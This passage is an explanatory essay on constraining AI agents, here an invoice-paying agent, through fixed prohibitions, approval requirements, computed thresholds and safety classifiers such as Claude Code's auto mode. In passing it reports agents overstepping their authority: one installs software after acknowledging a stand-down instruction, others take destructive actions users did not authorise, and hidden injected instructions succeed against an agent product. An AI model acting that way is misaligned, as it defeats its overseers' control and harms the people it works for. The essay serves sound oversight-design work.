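An auditor could never check enough $30,000 invoices to confirm that the agent is right about them often enough, but the company doesn't have to let the agent decide them alone. It can forbid some actions, require a person's approval for others, and use a computed threshold only for the rest.

### How the parts fit together

In the accounts department, the company might forbid the agent from changing a supplier's bank details. It might also require approval for every payment above $5,000 and for any payment to an account that changed in the past thirty days. For all other invoices, software would compute a threshold as before.

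The fixed thirty-day requirement catches a mistake that the threshold misses. If the agent wrongly reports that it is 0.995 sure of the $400 invoice with the changed bank details, it meets the 0.99 threshold and can pay. The thirty-day requirement still sends the invoice to a clerk.

Fixed limits protect the company only if ordinary software enforces them. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that acknowledged an instruction to stand down and then installed software. The instruction existed only as a message. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly over how well it stayed within its authorised scope, and released a successor in November.

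*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook on building agents, combines fixed and computed conditions in one formula. The agent escalates if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the budget it may spend on its own. The table applies the formula to the two invoices, with a budget of $500.

| Condition | $900 rent bill | $400 invoice, changed bank details |
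|---|---|---|
| Confidence below the threshold? | No (0.9999 against 0.9956) | Yes (0.9 against 0.99) |
| Irreversible? | No, the landlord would return the money | Probably, if a fraudster receives it |
| Above the budget? | Yes | No |
| Result | Ask | Ask |

The agent now catches the suspicious invoice but still asks about the rent. Because the formula joins its conditions with "or", adding a condition can never remove a question. The company could raise the budget to $5,000, or put the landlord on a list of payees whose payments need no approval.

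The company also needs to define "irreversible" carefully. If it counts every bank transfer as irreversible, the agent asks about every invoice and the threshold has no effect. If a model decides which transfers the company could recover, the irreversibility condition becomes a standard.

A list of allowed actions has an effect only if it is checked before the other conditions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) puts prohibitions first, then automatic approvals for low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. The mixed design instead checks the remaining actions against the computed threshold, so a person sees only the invoices that fall below it.

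*Think Before You Act* (2026) instead proposes that the agent escalate if a rule forbids the action, the action is irreversible, or the agent is unsure whether it has permission. An agent can be certain that an invoice is genuine but not know whether it has permission to pay, for example when the department that ordered the goods has spent its budget. The formula 1 − c/w covers this case only if p is the probability that the payment is both correct and authorised.

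The parts of the mixed design differ in when somebody settles their content.

| Part | Example | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Never change a supplier's bank details | Rule |
| Allowed actions | Pay this landlord up to $900 a month | Rule |
| Actions that need approval | Ask before paying an account that changed in the past thirty days | Rule for the agent, standard for the clerk who answers |
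| Everything else | Ask about this invoice if less than 0.99 sure | Micro-directive |

The approval list fixes in advance that a person will decide, but not what the person should decide.

### Which actions belong where

Kaplow's argument about frequency favours a fixed answer when one answer settles many similar cases. Rent is a good example, since the same landlord sends the same bill every month. A computed threshold is better for small invoices from hundreds of different suppliers, because a manager would otherwise have to write a rule for each supplier to prevent mistakes that cost $30 or $40 apiece.

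A company can have a person check every very large payment. Such payments are rare, which alone would be a reason not to study them in advance, but this rule takes one line to write and requires no study. A $4 check also costs very little compared with a $30,000 payment.

The company could use its audits to decide where the fixed limit should start. Suppose a clerk checks 47 of the agent's unreviewed payments each month and finds no errors for a year. After 564 clean checks, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.53%. At that rate, the expected loss from paying an invoice without asking exceeds the $4 cost of a check once the invoice is above roughly $755. Above that amount, the company can't conclude from the audit that paying without asking is cheaper. Supporting a $5,000 limit this way would take 3,744 clean checks, or more than six years at this pace. The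 calculation averages across all suppliers, so a cautious company would set a lower limit for new ones.

Fixed limits can also cover a series of actions, whereas the basic formula evaluates each action separately. If a fraudster splits a $900 bill into a hundred invoices of $9, a monthly cap of $500 on unapproved payments to any one supplier would stop the agent after 55 of them. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing permission software misses such patterns because it checks each request separately. In Tallam's example, an agent that has read confidential material may lose the right to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session, even if it could normally do so.

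Tallam also wants software to do more than allow or refuse an action. It could pause the agent, reduce the agent's permissions, change the details of the action, or delay, undo or escalate it. In the accounts department, delaying a doubtful payment until the next morning might give the real supplier time to complain about a forged invoice, without using a clerk's time.

### How Claude Code combines them

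Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, has a version of this design. It originally asked users to approve each command and file change. In August 2026, Anthropic made a different arrangement, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of agent actions. The first is a fixed list of allowed actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and any others the user has chosen to allow. The second is changes to files inside the user's project, which are allowed because the user can review and reverse them later. All other actions go to a classifier, a separate use of a language model that decides whether to block each one. The classifier has more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as mass deletion and sending internal data outside. Users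 can add categories and exceptions, and list the outside services they trust.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use explanations to get an action approved. An invoice checker could likewise look at the supplier's record and the payment but not the agent's argument for paying.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task instead of asking the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it has to stop and involve a person, so a fixed count limits how long the agent can rely on the model's judgement alone.

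Anthropic has published error rates from several tests of its classifier.

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands from employees' work | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless commands |
| Real cases where the agent overstepped | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in a coding study | 1,053 | Allowed 11% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from real work, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared version history. *Think Before You Act* would refer this kind of doubt about permission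 to a person.

The classifier's design implies a weighting of misses against unnecessary blocks, although it does not calculate a threshold from stated weights. A quick first pass blocks 8.5% of harmless commands and misses 6.6% of real cases of overstepping. A slower second pass re-examines only the commands the first pass flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, adding the second pass would be worthwhile only if a miss did less harm than about 780 unnecessary blocks.

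The last test in the table comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is still large. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious unintended harms in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those where people had approved the actions.

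Those figures are the company's own, and it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It also advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems, which amounts to putting those changes on an approval list.

OpenAI's competing product, Codex, can run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from mistakes. Huang and Zhou point out that this makes it safer for the agent to act without asking. Codex also has a mode that reviews actions automatically. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, hidden malicious instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Codex in that mode, and in none of 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode. Most of this difference can't be due to the classifier, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

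### Who sorts the actions

Somebody has to decide which actions the company forbids, which need approval, and which get a computed threshold. Huang and Zhou warn that if the categories are too coarse, the software blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, maintaining them becomes a burden. In Claude Code, Anthropic writes the defaults and customers adjust them. Leaving the sorting entirely to users looks risky, because people who wrote their own rules in Yan's study mostly chose "ask" and then approved most of the requests.

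A language model could sort the actions instead. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested the closely related ability to tell which conditions in a rule a fixed program can check and which need judgement. A program can check whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days, but not whether the conflict was important enough to disclose. Rhodes links this distinction to Kaplow's rules and standards, and notes that people used to draw the line in advance, while a deployed agent may have to draw it for every action.

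The 832 conditions came from six collections. Two contained clear cases, one was artificial, and the other three came from the European Union's AI Act, guidance from the American financial regulator FINRA, and the rules of a working credit agent. Four models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, sorted every condition under several versions of the instructions, giving about 22,000 answers.

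On the clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappa scores of 0.92 to 0.99. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. On the AI Act and the FINRA guidance, the scores were only 0.20 to 0.50. The table shows how often each model made each kind of mistake.

| Model | Regulations: judgement called checkable | Regulations: checkable called judgement | Agent's rules: judgement called checkable |
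|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

Calling a checkable condition a matter of judgement wastes a little money, because a model or a person has to decide something that a line of code could settle. Treating a matter of judgement as checkable is worse, because a program then approves actions without the condition ever reaching a person who could judge it. All four models made this second mistake more often on the agent's rules than on the regulations. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on the regulations and the least cautious on the agent's rules, so a company couldn't assume that a model cautious on one set of rules would be cautious on another.

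Accepting only the conditions that all four models classify as checkable doesn't help much either. In the agent's rules, all four classified 41 conditions as checkable, but seven of those needed judgement. Longer instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often on the regulations, but their classifications were correct for only 57.7% of the conditions on which they newly agreed. Classifying all of those conditions as checkable would have been correct 74.6% of the time.

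Rhodes suggests that models misjudged the agent's rules because those rules look mechanical. One forbids the agent to mark a customer's consent as recorded unless the customer has explicitly agreed. A program can read the consent field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only repeat the agent's claim. The same problem could arise if the invoice agent had a rule to pay only after the supplier has confirmed new bank details. If the agent ticks the "confirmed" box, software that reads the box can't verify that the supplier confirmed anything, so a clerk or the telephone system would have to record the confirmation.

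As a remedy, Rhodes proposes letting the models nominate conditions, then testing a program written for each one. The program has to rely on facts the agent can't write, respond when those facts change, and give the same answer when the record uses different words. On the agent's rules, this method admitted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly. It made fewer mistakes than unanimous agreement but left many more conditions for a model to judge.

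The evidence about agents' rules is thin because it comes from 73 conditions for one credit agent, only 24 of which needed judgement. For the regulations, another model supplied the correct answers. When Rhodes compared the models with a person's sorting of 53 whole FINRA rules, the models again disagreed with each other, but all four leaned towards caution. The four models are also old, though a small reasoning model Rhodes later added was even more willing to call judgement conditions checkable. The experiment did not test whether models can sort actions by how much harm they could do.

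Even so, the company has good reason to have people write the lists of forbidden, allowed and approval-only actions before the agent starts work. A model could suggest entries, but if it decides as it works which fixed limits apply, the company is again relying on the judgement that the limits were meant to constrain.

### How exceptions wear the limits away

People may gradually abandon fixed limits even if the limits sort actions well at first. The manager in accounts might grow tired of approving the rent every month and exempt it. Later she might exempt all established suppliers, because most of their invoices are genuine too. If that exemption also overrides the thirty-day requirement, an established supplier whose bank details changed yesterday could be paid any sum without a clerk seeing it.

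Claude Code's users have done something similar. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some kinds of command without approval, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow almost anything in practice, because they let the agent run any program written in a common language. 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

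Approvals can weaken a limit even when nobody changes the settings. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen fifty or more requests, which suggests that people stop paying attention.

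This affects the value of asking about the $400 invoice. A clerk who always caught false invoices would prevent the expected loss of $40 for $4. A clerk who caught only 13.6% of them would prevent $5.44 on average, barely more than the check costs. At 5%, she would prevent $2, and the company would do better not to ask her. Checking an invoice is different from approving a command, so these rates are only illustrative, but they are a reason to keep the approval list short. Users do seem to look harder at larger and rarer decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though perhaps often because they want something different rather than because they see a danger.

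Exceptions don't always weaken a rule. Kaplow pointed out that a rule can be as detailed as its author likes, and an exception allowing payments of $900 a month to one landlord's account makes the rule fit better while keeping it a fixed command that an auditor can read. Exceptions cause trouble when people write them to stop the questions, without evidence that the actions are safe. The company could require every exception to name an account and an amount, and to expire after a year unless somebody renews it.

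Anthropic took a firmer approach. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores users' broadest exceptions and sends those commands to the classifier. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secret data outside, even when the user asks. But a model still has to recognise that a command would leak data, and in the earlier test the classifier let 5.7% of such attempts through. The user can also run the command personally or switch to another mode, where the old exceptions apply again. An organisation's administrators can choose the default mode for everybody, and the accounts department would similarly need to prevent the people whom a limit interrupts from removing it.
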